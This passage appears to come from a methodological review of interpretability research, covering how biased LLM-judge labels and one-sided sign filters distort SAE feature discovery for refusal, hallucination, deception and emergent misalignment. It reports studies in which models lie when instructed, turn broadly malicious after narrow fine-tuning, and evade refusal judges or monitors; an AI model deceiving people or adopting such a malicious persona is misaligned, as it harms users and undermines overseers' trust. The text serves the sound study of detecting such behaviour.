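Let μ₁ be a feature's mean activation on texts with the behaviour and μ₀ its mean on texts without it, so the true difference is δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose the label errors are unrelated to the feature once the behaviour is known. Among real refusals, for instance, the feature is then equally active on average whether the classifier labelled them correctly or not. The texts with a positive label are a mixture of both kinds, and their mean activation is

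PPV·μ₁ + (1 − PPV)·μ₀

The mean for texts with a negative label is

(1 − NPV)·μ₁ + NPV·μ₀

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (PPV + NPV − 1)·μ₁ − (PPV + NPV − 1)·μ₀, so the measured difference is

δ(PPV + NPV − 1)

Errors of this kind shrink δ by the same factor for every feature. They can hide a feature, but a δ of zero stays zero, so they can't create one. The sign of δ reverses only if the labels are worse than guessing. The ranking of features by raw difference stays the same, apart from extra noise.

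The factor also depends on how common the behaviour is. Take a classifier that catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other replies. If half of all replies are refusals, PPV and NPV are both 0.9 and the difference shrinks to 80% of its true size. If only 5% are refusals, most of the flagged replies are false alarms. PPV falls to 0.32, NPV rises to 0.99, and the difference shrinks to 32% of its true size. Researchers can easily miss features for rare behaviours, even with a classifier that performs well on balanced data.

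### Errors that follow a cue create a difference

Suppose a researcher has 200 refusals and 200 compliant answers, and 50 replies in each group contain a disclaimer, such as a reminder to consult a doctor. A latent that is active exactly when a reply contains a disclaimer is active on 25% of each group, so it does not distinguish refusals from compliance. But the researcher doesn't know the true groups and relies on a classifier. The classifier mislabels 40 of the 50 compliant answers with disclaimers as refusals and makes no other errors, so it labels 360 of the 400 replies (90%) correctly.

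The classifier labels 240 replies as refusals, and 50 + 40 = 90 of them (37.5%) contain a disclaimer. It labels the other 160 as compliant, and only 10 of them (6.25%) contain a disclaimer. With these labels, the latent appears to track refusal.

| Labels | Latent active on "refusals" | Latent active on "compliances" | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0 |
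| 40 compliant answers mislabelled at random | 60 of 240 (25%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 0 |
| 40 disclaimed compliant answers mislabelled | 90 of 240 (37.5%) | 10 of 160 (6.25%) | 31.25 |

The last two rows have the same number of errors and the same accuracy. In the middle row, the errors are spread evenly across the compliant answers, so only 10 of them affect disclaimed answers.

The false difference is more than eight times its standard error, so it would pass a significance test. Labelling more replies with the same classifier would make it look more certain. Here PPV is 200/240 = 0.83 and NPV is 1, so a refusal latent unrelated to disclaimers keeps 83% of its true difference. If that true difference is 35 points, the refusal latent scores 29 points and ranks below the disclaimer latent, even though it is the real feature.

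Overall agreement statistics wouldn't reveal the problem either. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This classifier has a kappa of 0.80 against the true labels, higher than the kappas of several real judges described below.

### How refusal judges err

Some refusal judges make errors much like those in the worked case. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two LLM judges with one author's hand labels on 100 responses, a sample that deliberately favoured difficult cases. The judges agreed with each other on 89 responses, and their shared label matched the human one on 81 of those. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled a response as a full or partial refusal when the human had labelled it as compliance.

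These counts give a PPV of 59/66 = 0.89 and an NPV of 22/23 = 0.96, so if the errors were random, the measured difference would be about 85% of the true one. The errors are mostly in one direction, which suggests looking for a misleading cue among the compliant answers labelled as refusals. This pattern doesn't prove that a cue is responsible, because a judge with a low threshold for refusal would also produce it.

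*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 erred in a similar direction when it judged whether responses complied, refused or deflected. On 300 responses, two human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.95) but much less with the judge (0.60 and 0.63). In most of the disagreements, the judge labelled the response "deflected" and the annotators labelled it "complied". The annotators' close agreement with each other makes it unlikely that the responses were simply ambiguous. A researcher who grouped deflections with refusals would therefore put many compliant answers in the refusal group.

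A judge that is accurate on one label can be poor on another. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules, two reviewers checked a judge on 200 cases. Kappa was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether the model helped, deflected or refused outright, but between 0.50 and 0.59 for two other labels, engagement and harm, because the judge applied both too often. When the judge did not apply these labels, it was nearly always right (NPV was 96% for engagement and 100% for harm). A high NPV is enough for a study that relies only on the negative labels, but an activation difference also depends on how often the positive labels are correct (PPV).

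Some refusal labels are nearly error-free. The judge in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) separated refusals from made-up answers, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 randomly sampled responses, so the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. This distinction was easy, however, and agreement was only 83% and 86% in the study's two other validation settings.

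### A cue behind hallucination labels

The most direct evidence that a cue causes label errors comes from research on hallucination, where a model states something false or made up. Benchmarks often compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. A model asked who wrote *Frankenstein* might reply "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818". If the reference is just "Mary Shelley", a judge that requires the reference to support every claim will label this correct reply a hallucination.

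Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. A human annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models, 499 as correct and 401 as hallucinations. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, and another asked whether the answer was factually correct. The table shows the combined errors of four of the seven judges.

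| Judge | Support prompt: correct answers flagged (of 499) | Support prompt: hallucinations missed (of 401) | Correctness prompt: correct answers flagged | Correctness prompt: hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the correct answers as hallucinations and missed almost no actual hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7, the other frontier model among the judges, made far fewer errors with the same prompt, so using a capable judge does not guarantee that it interprets the prompt correctly. Changing the prompt greatly reduced the false alarms but caused Llama-3-8B to miss most of the hallucinations.

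To test whether additional details caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues removed them from the answers and had the answers judged again with the support prompt. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the additional details explain much of the error, but not all of it. With labels like these, a latent that responds to extra names and dates would probably look like a hallucination feature, for the same reason that the disclaimer latent looks like a refusal feature.

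The human labels have limits too. One annotator's labels were the standard for all 900 answers. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Their disagreement can't explain errors as one-sided as 381 against 4.

Older automatic labels are based on word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares one such measure, ROUGE, with human judgements of 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. ROUGE had high precision but missed many hallucinations, so a detector that correctly flags these scores lower on a benchmark with ROUGE labels. Valjakka and colleagues found that the best ROUGE threshold was lower for the model that wrote longer answers. A single fixed threshold therefore treats long and short answers differently, which makes length another possible cue to the label.

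### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often label errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Each test compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. Feature discovery makes the same kind of comparison between texts on which a latent is active and texts on which it isn't.

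Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave. The average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. When the human labels showed no significant difference, the LLM labels showed a significant difference in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 8% for completely random labels. When there was a real difference, the LLM labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 4% to 16% of cases.

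The comparison with random labels makes the LLM labels look somewhat worse than they are. Random labels contain no information, so they rarely produce a difference, and they missed 93% of the real ones. Some differences counted as false also fell just short of significance with the human labels, so changing a few labels could reverse the conclusion. A fairer baseline adds random errors to correct labels until they are only as accurate as the LLM labels. For several models and tasks, the LLM labels led to more wrong conclusions than this baseline, which suggests that the LLM's errors depended on properties of the texts.

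Label accuracy was a poor predictor of the risk of a wrong conclusion. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that combines precision and recall) still had a 50% risk. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, researchers could still find a statistically significant one by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current judges may be more accurate, but the 2026 studies of refusal and hallucination labels suggest that errors still tend to go in one direction.

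### Why random flips and a second judge may not help

A common robustness check is to flip some labels at random and see whether the result still holds. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *XL-SafetyBench* for a benchmark of model safety in ten countries. They ran 1,000 simulations that flipped a judge's labels at rates based on its disagreement with human annotators, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They conclude that their findings are robust to random errors but acknowledge that the simulations don't rule out systematic bias.

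In the worked case, suppose the researcher flips 10% of the classifier's labels in each group at random. The disclaimer latent is then active on about 35% of "refusals" and 11% of "compliances", so the difference falls from 31 points to 25. The false feature still passes the robustness check because random flips weaken the link between the label and the disclaimer but can't reveal that the link is an error.

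Another common check uses a second judge from a different developer. Choi and colleagues compared judges on 500 responses to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human annotators on 80.3% of the responses, and Qwen3.5-397B on 84.2%. If their errors were independent, the two judges would agree with each other on about 71%. The kappa between the two judges was 0.84, which requires agreement on at least about 92%. Their kappas with the humans were only 0.59 and 0.69.

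Choi and colleagues reasonably take the agreement between judges as evidence that the findings don't depend on the choice of judge, but the judges could share the same errors. The errors might instead be in the human labels, since only one annotator checked the responses for each country. On the benchmark's cultural questions, the two judges agreed with the humans almost as well as with each other, so shared errors aren't inevitable. A second judge is useful because its disagreements with the first show people which texts to check. Labels that both judges agree on can still be wrong, as eight of 89 were in the refusal study.

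### Labels taken from the instruction

Deception researchers often avoid using a judge by labelling a text as deceptive if the system prompt told the model to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues inserted the same factual statements as replies to honest and dishonest prompts, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in wording. They also left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't use whether the completed statement was true. The label always matches the prompt, but the model hasn't deceived anyone, because the researchers supplied the reply. A probe trained this way detects the effect of an instruction to deceive. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether it also detects deception.

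When the model writes its own replies, it may not follow the instruction. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B lied on 79.7% of the trials in which it was told to lie, and Qwen2.5-14B on 93.7%. Labelling each trial by its instruction would therefore give a PPV of 0.80 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Both models nearly always told the truth when they were supposed to, so NPV would be close to 1 and random failures to follow the instruction would do little harm.

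Label errors can also be systematic. The Llama and Mistral models that learned to give rivals the same answer every time answered falsely on 46.5% and 53.5% of rival trials. The label "deceptive" was wrong on exactly the trials where the bit matched that answer, although the overall rates look like inconsistent lying. Jayabahu found this by calculating the rate separately for each value of the bit, and recommends that other researchers do the same.

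A more direct test applies probes trained on instructed deception to spontaneous (uninstructed) deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports tests in both directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception. The best probes trained on instructed deception scored about 0.9 on spontaneous cases, so they detected more than the instruction, but they did worse than probes trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on instructed cases to identify the type of deception did no better than chance on spontaneous cases. Labels from instructions may therefore be adequate for a general deception feature but not for more specific ones.

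Researchers can also keep the instruction from predicting the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes, which differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on nearly 130,000 responses in which the system prompt supplies some information and the reply either repeats or contradicts it. The system prompts are the same for true and false replies, so they can't predict the label. But every false reply contradicts something earlier in the text, so the probe might detect contradiction, which also occurs when a model corrects a user's mistake.

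### Labels in synthetic data

In synthetic data, the label usually comes from the request that produced the text, such as a request for a harmless biology question. Even if every label is correct, the labels can correlate with a stylistic cue, because the model that generates the texts may write harmless and harmful questions differently.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. Some classifiers used a model's raw activations and others used SAE latents. They read the texts that activated the most important latents and found that one latent, which counted strongly towards "harmless", responded to academic formatting requests, such as a word limit or italic headings.

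In three synthetic test sets, this latent was active on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on these three sets but not on two other synthetic sets or a set of human prompts. The latent was therefore useful only where the synthetic data linked formatting with harmlessness. When the researchers added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the latent-based classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. Both had learned the cue, but the latents made it possible to identify.

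The synthetic data could also have led to the wrong choice of method. On every synthetic set, taking each latent's highest activation in the prompt worked better than using only the last token, but the last token worked better on the human prompts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations in the synthetic data may have contributed to this difference. They describe the work as preliminary, but the comparison between synthetic and human prompts is easy to repeat. If a latent helps on synthetic texts but not on human ones, researchers should suspect that it reflects how the synthetic texts were made.

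### What a small set of trusted labels can correct

The most reliable check is to have people label a random sample of the texts without seeing the automatic labels. In the worked case, a sample of 100 replies would contain about 12 compliant answers with a disclaimer, and the classifier would have mislabelled about 10 of them and none of the 38 or so compliant answers without one. The overall error rate of 10% doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in answers with a disclaimer, so it has to be broken down by cue.

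To break errors down, researchers need to know which texts contain the cue, and judges can often help identify them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge identified refusals with 95% accuracy on 100 responses and recognised apologies with a kappa of 0.93. Researchers could use such a judge to find texts with a suspected cue and have people label more of them. The sample would then no longer be random, so they would need to reweight the results.

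Human labels can also correct the automatic ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study methods that combine a small human-labelled set with a large set of judge labels to estimate how often a model fails. The classical method, known as Rogan–Gladen, uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of other texts it wrongly flags. If a behaviour occurs in a share θ of texts, the judge flags a share

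q = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked case, TPR is 1, FPR is 40/200 = 0.2 and q is 240/400 = 0.6, so θ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which is the correct share of refusals. But the same correction fails when the researcher asks whether refusals are more common among replies with a disclaimer.

| Replies | Labelled as refusals | Corrected with the overall FPR | Corrected with the group's own FPR | Truth |
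|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a disclaimer | 90% | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Without a disclaimer | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |

Using a single error rate for all replies widens the false gap from 40 points to 50, but using separate rates of 0.8 with a disclaimer and 0 without one removes it. Shen and colleagues also argue that judges are rarely equally reliable on all texts, and they estimate separate error rates for groups of texts. This reduced the squared error of their estimates by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. However, they group texts by the judge's confidence, which won't separate out the disclaimed replies if the judge is confident about its mistakes.

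Prediction-powered inference, another method that Shen and colleagues compare, can correct a latent's score without anyone naming the cue. It calculates a quantity from the judge's labels on all texts, measures the error in that quantity on the human-labelled sample, and subtracts the error. In the worked case, the classifier's labels imply 90 disclaimed refusals among 400 replies. A random sample of 100 would contain about 10 disclaimed compliant answers with the wrong label, or about 40 among all 400. Subtracting 40 from 90 leaves 50, the true number of disclaimed refusals. Because the calculation uses the latent's own activity, it works for any cue that the latent responds to.

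The human-labelled sample limits how precise the correction can be. With 100 human labels and a large pool of texts like those in the worked case, the corrected difference for the disclaimer latent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, about the same as with the 100 human labels alone. The classifier labels add little precision here because their errors fall entirely on replies that activate this latent. They would add more for a latent whose activation is unrelated to the errors.

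Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested 21 ways to use human labels. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones, without any further correction, still produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. With 100 human labels, a correction method called confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5%, while using only the human labels gave about 10%. But correction methods also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

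All these methods assume that the trusted labels are correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to match them scored the rest. Comparing a judge with those scores mostly measures its agreement with another model. People can also apply the wrong criterion consistently. If the annotators in the worked case mistook disclaimers for refusals, as the classifier did, they would agree with each other and with the classifier, and no correction would remove the false difference.

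Human labelling for feature discovery takes less work than it may seem, because people label texts rather than latents, so the same 500 labelled replies can be used to rescore every candidate. Rare cues remain a problem. If only 2% of replies contain a cue, a random sample of 500 will include about ten such replies, too few to measure the judge's error rate on them with any precision.

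## What does keeping only one sign of the activation difference do?

Many pipelines keep only the features whose activation difference is positive. Researchers usually want a feature that activates with the behaviour, because a monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the feature is active. Such a feature is also easier to name, since texts that show the behaviour activate it. The filter also leaves fewer features to steer with, which saves work.

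The filter has costs, however. It removes features that may matter, and it can give a misleading impression of the ones it keeps.

### Features that fall with the behaviour

After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice in a narrow domain, it became malicious more generally, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Wang and colleagues' final ten latents all became more active during this training. Apart from the "toxic persona" latent, most were related to sarcasm or fiction. Adding these latents made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. The results suggest that training on bad advice activates representations of bad characters that the model already had. But because the latents were ranked by how much their activation increased, the method could not find any that the training switched off.

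In December 2025 OpenAI published a follow-up on the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. It tested whether adding each one back would re-align the misaligned models, and several did. Most of the ten most effective latents were related to giving advice or to the answers in question-and-answer texts. The most effective was the latent whose activation had fallen most, which the original one-sided ranking had excluded. Adding it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent, whereas the other re-aligning latents all made answers less coherent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent, and it is most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

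OpenAI also reports that the persona latents whose activation rose could push a model towards misalignment or away from it. Many of the best assistant latents could re-align a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

This is plausible, because moving a model away from its usual character doesn't determine which character replaces it. When OpenAI steered against the top assistant latent, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", not as malicious. But OpenAI selected the persona latents for making the original model misaligned, and the assistant latents for re-aligning the misaligned models. Latents tend to do worse on a test that wasn't used to select them, which may explain some of the assistant latents'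 weakness at causing misalignment. It doesn't explain why the persona latents did well on both tests. Selecting both groups by the same test would give a fairer comparison.

A latent's activation can also fall without the model suppressing anything. The SAE in these studies keeps 64 latents active on each token. Suppose a smaller one keeps only the two highest-scoring latents, and latents A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1. The SAE keeps A and B. If training raises only C's score, to 4, the SAE keeps C and A, and B's activation drops from 2 to 0 even though its score hasn't changed. Steering shows that adding the assistant latent re-aligns the models, but not that losing it caused the misalignment. Comparing the latents' scores from before the SAE selects which ones to keep would help to show whether the assistant latent's own score fell.

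### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of four open models on harmful answers and another on good answers from the same field. For each field, they took the 200 latents that were most raised in the harmful copy relative to the good one, and the 200 that were most lowered. Most had no obvious connection with misalignment. Among those that did, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while latents for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. The SAEs for the two Gemma models don't fix the number of active latents per token, so the falls are unlikely to be explained entirely by rising latents crowding out others.

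Adding back a single lowered latent was often enough to re-align a model. The table shows results for models trained on harmful medical answers.

| Model | Latent added back | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant role claims | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety consent warning | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.50% | 1.25% |

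These results support OpenAI's finding that the falling latents matter. But such latents may not all be "protective", since the one in the last row seems to be about polite phrasing, not safety.

The evidence on the asymmetry is mixed. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the rising latents that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it across fields. Vetter and colleagues describe adding the lowered latents to misaligned models, but they don't describe subtracting them from well-behaved ones, and OpenAI's claim depends mostly on that second test.

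The sign and size of a change don't identify the latents that control the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a latent had shifted and how well it steered. In GPT-4o, the ten latents that steered most strongly ranked from 10th to 573rd by increase in activation. When they steered three of the models with random latents from the group that had shifted most, the highest misalignment rate they could reach without too much incoherence averaged 0.2% or less. For latents chosen by reading descriptions, it averaged 2.2% to 4.6%.

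In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) kept latents of both signs, taking the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most when Llama-3.1-8B learned to give bad financial advice. They used the sign to choose the steering direction, pushing each latent the way training had moved it in the original model and the opposite way in the misaligned model. In a new training run, they then penalized harmful-direction movement in the 20 latents that best caused and repaired misalignment. On prompts not used in the selection, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty. A much stronger penalty reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent.

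The penalty worked less well when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled the signs, so the direction of each change carried useful information. Penalising the 20 latents with the largest changes, without steering tests, helped only partly, and penalising 20 random latents didn't help.

### A sign that the filter guarantees

A positive filter keeps only features that are more active when the behaviour is present in the data used for selection. A statement such as "all 40 selected features were more active during deception" therefore only restates the selection rule.

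Suppose no latent has any real relation to the behaviour and the two groups contain the same number of texts. Swapping the group labels would reverse the sign of every difference, so a positive difference is as likely as a negative one. About half of the latents with a non-zero difference therefore pass the filter. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.1, the differences that pass average about +0.08. On new texts, the same latents' differences would average zero, and about half would be negative.

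Many latents never activate on a small set of prompts, so their difference is exactly zero. Vetter and colleagues found a non-zero change in only 7–27% of latents. But the dictionaries are so large that many latents still pass the sign filter. If 10% of an SAE's 131,072 latents change, about half of those, or roughly 6,500, would pass by chance.

When the groups are unequal in size, the filter may pass far more than half of the unrelated latents. If 80 texts show the behaviour and 20 don't, a latent that is active on just one text, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of passing, because that is the chance that the text belongs to the larger group. Rarely active latents are common in SAEs, so it is worth making the groups equal.

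To test whether the signs of the selected features hold, a researcher can fix the list and the predicted signs in advance, then count how many features rise again on new texts. If 20 features had no real effect and varied independently, 16 or more would rise only 0.6% of the time. In practice, features measured on the same texts are correlated, so 0.6% is too low. How large a difference chance can produce among thousands of latents is a separate problem. If the new texts come from the same source, a repeated sign rules out noise, but a confound could still explain it.

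Comparing with a harmless condition reveals more about confounds. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a search in Llama and Qwen that kept the 200 latents most boosted by training on bad medical advice. The researchers then chose ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment. In Llama, these ten also rose after training on good data, and the researchers were surprised by how much. They rose more after bad data, so they may still be related to misalignment, but part of the increase must have another cause.

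Vetter and colleagues removed such shared changes by subtracting the copy trained on good answers. A negative sign then means that a latent is less active than in that copy, even if it is more active than in the original model. Suppose a latent averages 1.0 in the original model, 1.6 after training on good answers and 1.2 after training on harmful ones. In the harmful copy, it is 0.2 higher than in the original model but 0.4 lower than in the good copy. A positive filter would keep it in the first comparison and drop it in the second, so "suppressed" is meaningful only if the researcher states the baseline.

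### When pooling reverses the sign

The sign can also be wrong because of how a researcher combines different kinds of text. Consider a latent measured on medical and coding prompts, with the number of texts in brackets:

| Topic | Mean with the behaviour | Mean without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.8 (80) | 1.0 (20) | −0.2 |
| Coding | 0.1 (20) | 0.3 (80) | −0.2 |
| Pooled | 0.66 (100) | 0.44 (100) | +0.22 |

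The pooled mean is (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.66 with the behaviour and (20 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.3)/100 = 0.44 without it. The latent is less active with the behaviour on each topic but more active with it in the combined data, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The pooled difference is positive because the latent is much more active on medical prompts, and most texts with the behaviour are medical. In the formula α + β[P(C=1|B=1) − P(C=1|B=0)], the cue C is now a medical topic. The behaviour's own effect is α = −0.2, and the effect of a medical topic is β = 0.7. Medical prompts make up 80% of the texts with the behaviour and 20% of those without it, so the pooled difference is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.22.

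A positive filter keeps this latent, and a researcher who reads the texts that activate it most might describe it as a feature for medical misbehaviour. The filter can also discard a latent that does respond to the behaviour. If α = 0.2 and β = −0.7, the latent's activation rises by 0.2 with the behaviour within each topic, but its pooled difference is −0.22, so the filter removes it.

For the latent in the table, the sign reverses only if the share of medical prompts differs between the groups by more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percentage points. With shares of 60% and 40%, the pooled difference would be −0.06, which has the correct sign but is much too small.

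The remedy is to calculate the difference within each topic and then average the results, giving each topic the same weight in both groups. Here the average is −0.2. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their models ran on the same prompts. This correction works only for topics the researcher has recorded. It can also mislead if the topic results from the behaviour, for example if a model evades a question by changing the subject.

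If the signs differ between topics, even a properly weighted average can hide this. A latent that rises by 0.3 on medical prompts and falls by 0.3 on coding prompts averages zero. Researchers should look at the difference for each topic before they filter by sign.

### Latents that cannot go below zero

A model can represent the two ends of many properties as opposite directions along one line. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out that an ordinary SAE, whose latents can't be negative, either needs a separate latent for each end or leaves one end out. If a behaviour moves activations from one end to the other, one latent rises and its partner falls, and a positive filter keeps only the rise. If the SAE has a latent only for the end that falls, the filter keeps nothing.

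Negative values also cause a problem when researchers use an SAE to interpret a steering vector, such as a difference-in-means direction. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) studies a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Mayne and colleagues computed the vector in Gemma 2 2B by subtracting activations on uncorrigible or neutral answers from activations on corrigible ones. Of the latents that were active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the answers that weren't corrigible, so the vector should have negative components along roughly half of the relevant latents. The SAE gave these latents a value of zero, as though they were irrelevant.

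A negative component on one latent can also appear as a positive component on another. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible answers and inactive on the corrigible ones, so the vector points away from its direction. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of answer, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The SAE therefore represented the vector as increasing latent 3517.

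A simplified example shows how this happens. Let latent P have the direction (1, 0) and latent Q the direction (−0.82, 0.57), and let the steering vector be (−2, 0). Ignoring the encoder's constant term, and assuming that it uses the same directions as the decoder, the SAE computes

P: max(0, −2 × 1) = 0

Q: max(0, −2 × −0.82) = 1.64

A researcher would conclude that the vector switches Q on, although what it mainly does is switch P off.

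In a real SAE, the constant term adds to the problem. The encoder is designed for full activations, which are much larger than the difference between two of them, so the constant can dominate the result when the input is a difference. The most active latent for the corrigibility vector had a value of 95.04, and the same latent had a value of 89.06 for an all-zero vector.

Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on both sets of activations first and subtracting afterwards. Suppose the activations in the simplified example are (1, 0) for corrigible answers and (3, 0) for the others. P is then 1 for corrigible answers and 3 for the others, Q is 0 for both, and subtracting correctly gives −2 for P and 0 for Q. Most feature searches already compute the activation difference in this order, which keeps negative values until a sign filter removes them. However, the SAE's errors enter twice,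 once for each set of activations.

The search in Llama and Qwen instead scored each latent by the cosine similarity between its direction and the difference-in-means direction. This avoids the constant term and allows negative scores. But Q would still score 0.82 and P would score −1, so a filter for positive scores would keep only Q. Checking whether a selected latent is ever active on the texts would catch this mistake.

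### What signed SAEs change

Some newer SAEs let a latent take negative values. Zhu and colleagues propose one that keeps the latents with the largest absolute values on each token. In one example, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds instead. A latent is positive if its score is above the upper threshold, negative if it is below the lower one, and zero in between. They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary SAE with twice as many, at three places in each of two small language models. The signed SAE reconstructed activations about equally well, and its share of latents that were never active was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Letting one direction serve both signs therefore makes better use of the dictionary.

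In a blinded audit, however, judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's positive and negative sides, and the same was true of nearly opposite latents in ordinary SAEs. One latent in Pythia-1B, for example, has the words "Parent Revolution" on one side and references to media owned by Murdoch on the other. "Man" and "woman" may be an unusually tidy example. Signed latents did better in steering, where adjusting a single one steered the model in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" ordinary latents did not. Wieciech and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion parameters and no assistant training, so it remains open whether signed latents would help with behaviours like refusal.

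A sign filter makes no sense for a signed SAE. Reversing both a latent's direction and the sign of its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because (−f)(−d) = fd. If a latent represents "man" on one side and "woman" on the other, either side can end up positive after training. If two training runs produced SAEs that differed only in this sign, a positive filter would keep the latent in one and drop it in the other. Researchers should therefore rank signed latents by absolute difference and interpret each side separately.

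### Ranking by absolute difference

Ranking by absolute difference also works for ordinary SAEs. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used it to find features of writing that might affect readers, such as what makes a comment at a council meeting seem civil. After subtracting each latent's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, they kept between 16 and 256 latents with the largest absolute difference between civil and uncivil comments. Keeping both signs suits their question, because a latent for insults that is less active in civil comments is as useful as a latent for thanks that is more active in them.

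Ranking by absolute difference can still favour one sign. A latent that averages 0.1 on ordinary texts can fall by at most 0.1 but can rise by much more, so rises tend to fill the top of a ranking of raw differences. Standardising by each latent's scale reduces this problem. Taking a fixed number of latents from each end of a signed ranking, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, guarantees that falling latents reach the next stage, but it doubles the number of candidates to steer and may admit weak ones from the less important end.

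Taking the absolute value doesn't correct a wrong sign. The latent in the medical and coding example would enter the ranking at 0.22, and a researcher would still describe it as rising with the behaviour. It also lets through more false positives. If no latent has a real difference and the threshold is two standard errors, a positive filter passes about 2.3% of latents and an absolute one about 4.6%.

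### When a one-sided filter is justified

A one-sided filter is reasonable when changes in one direction are enough for the purpose. A developer who needs an alarm can look only for features that rise, since the alarm doesn't have to respond to everything that changed. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" latent rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. This makes the latent useful as a warning sign whether or not other latents fell.

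Keeping only one sign is also reasonable when a researcher predicts the sign before looking at the data. If an earlier study found that a latent's activation rises when a model treats a prompt as a test, a follow-up can fairly test only for a rise. Choosing the sign after seeing the results and then using a one-sided test halves the reported p-value without justification.

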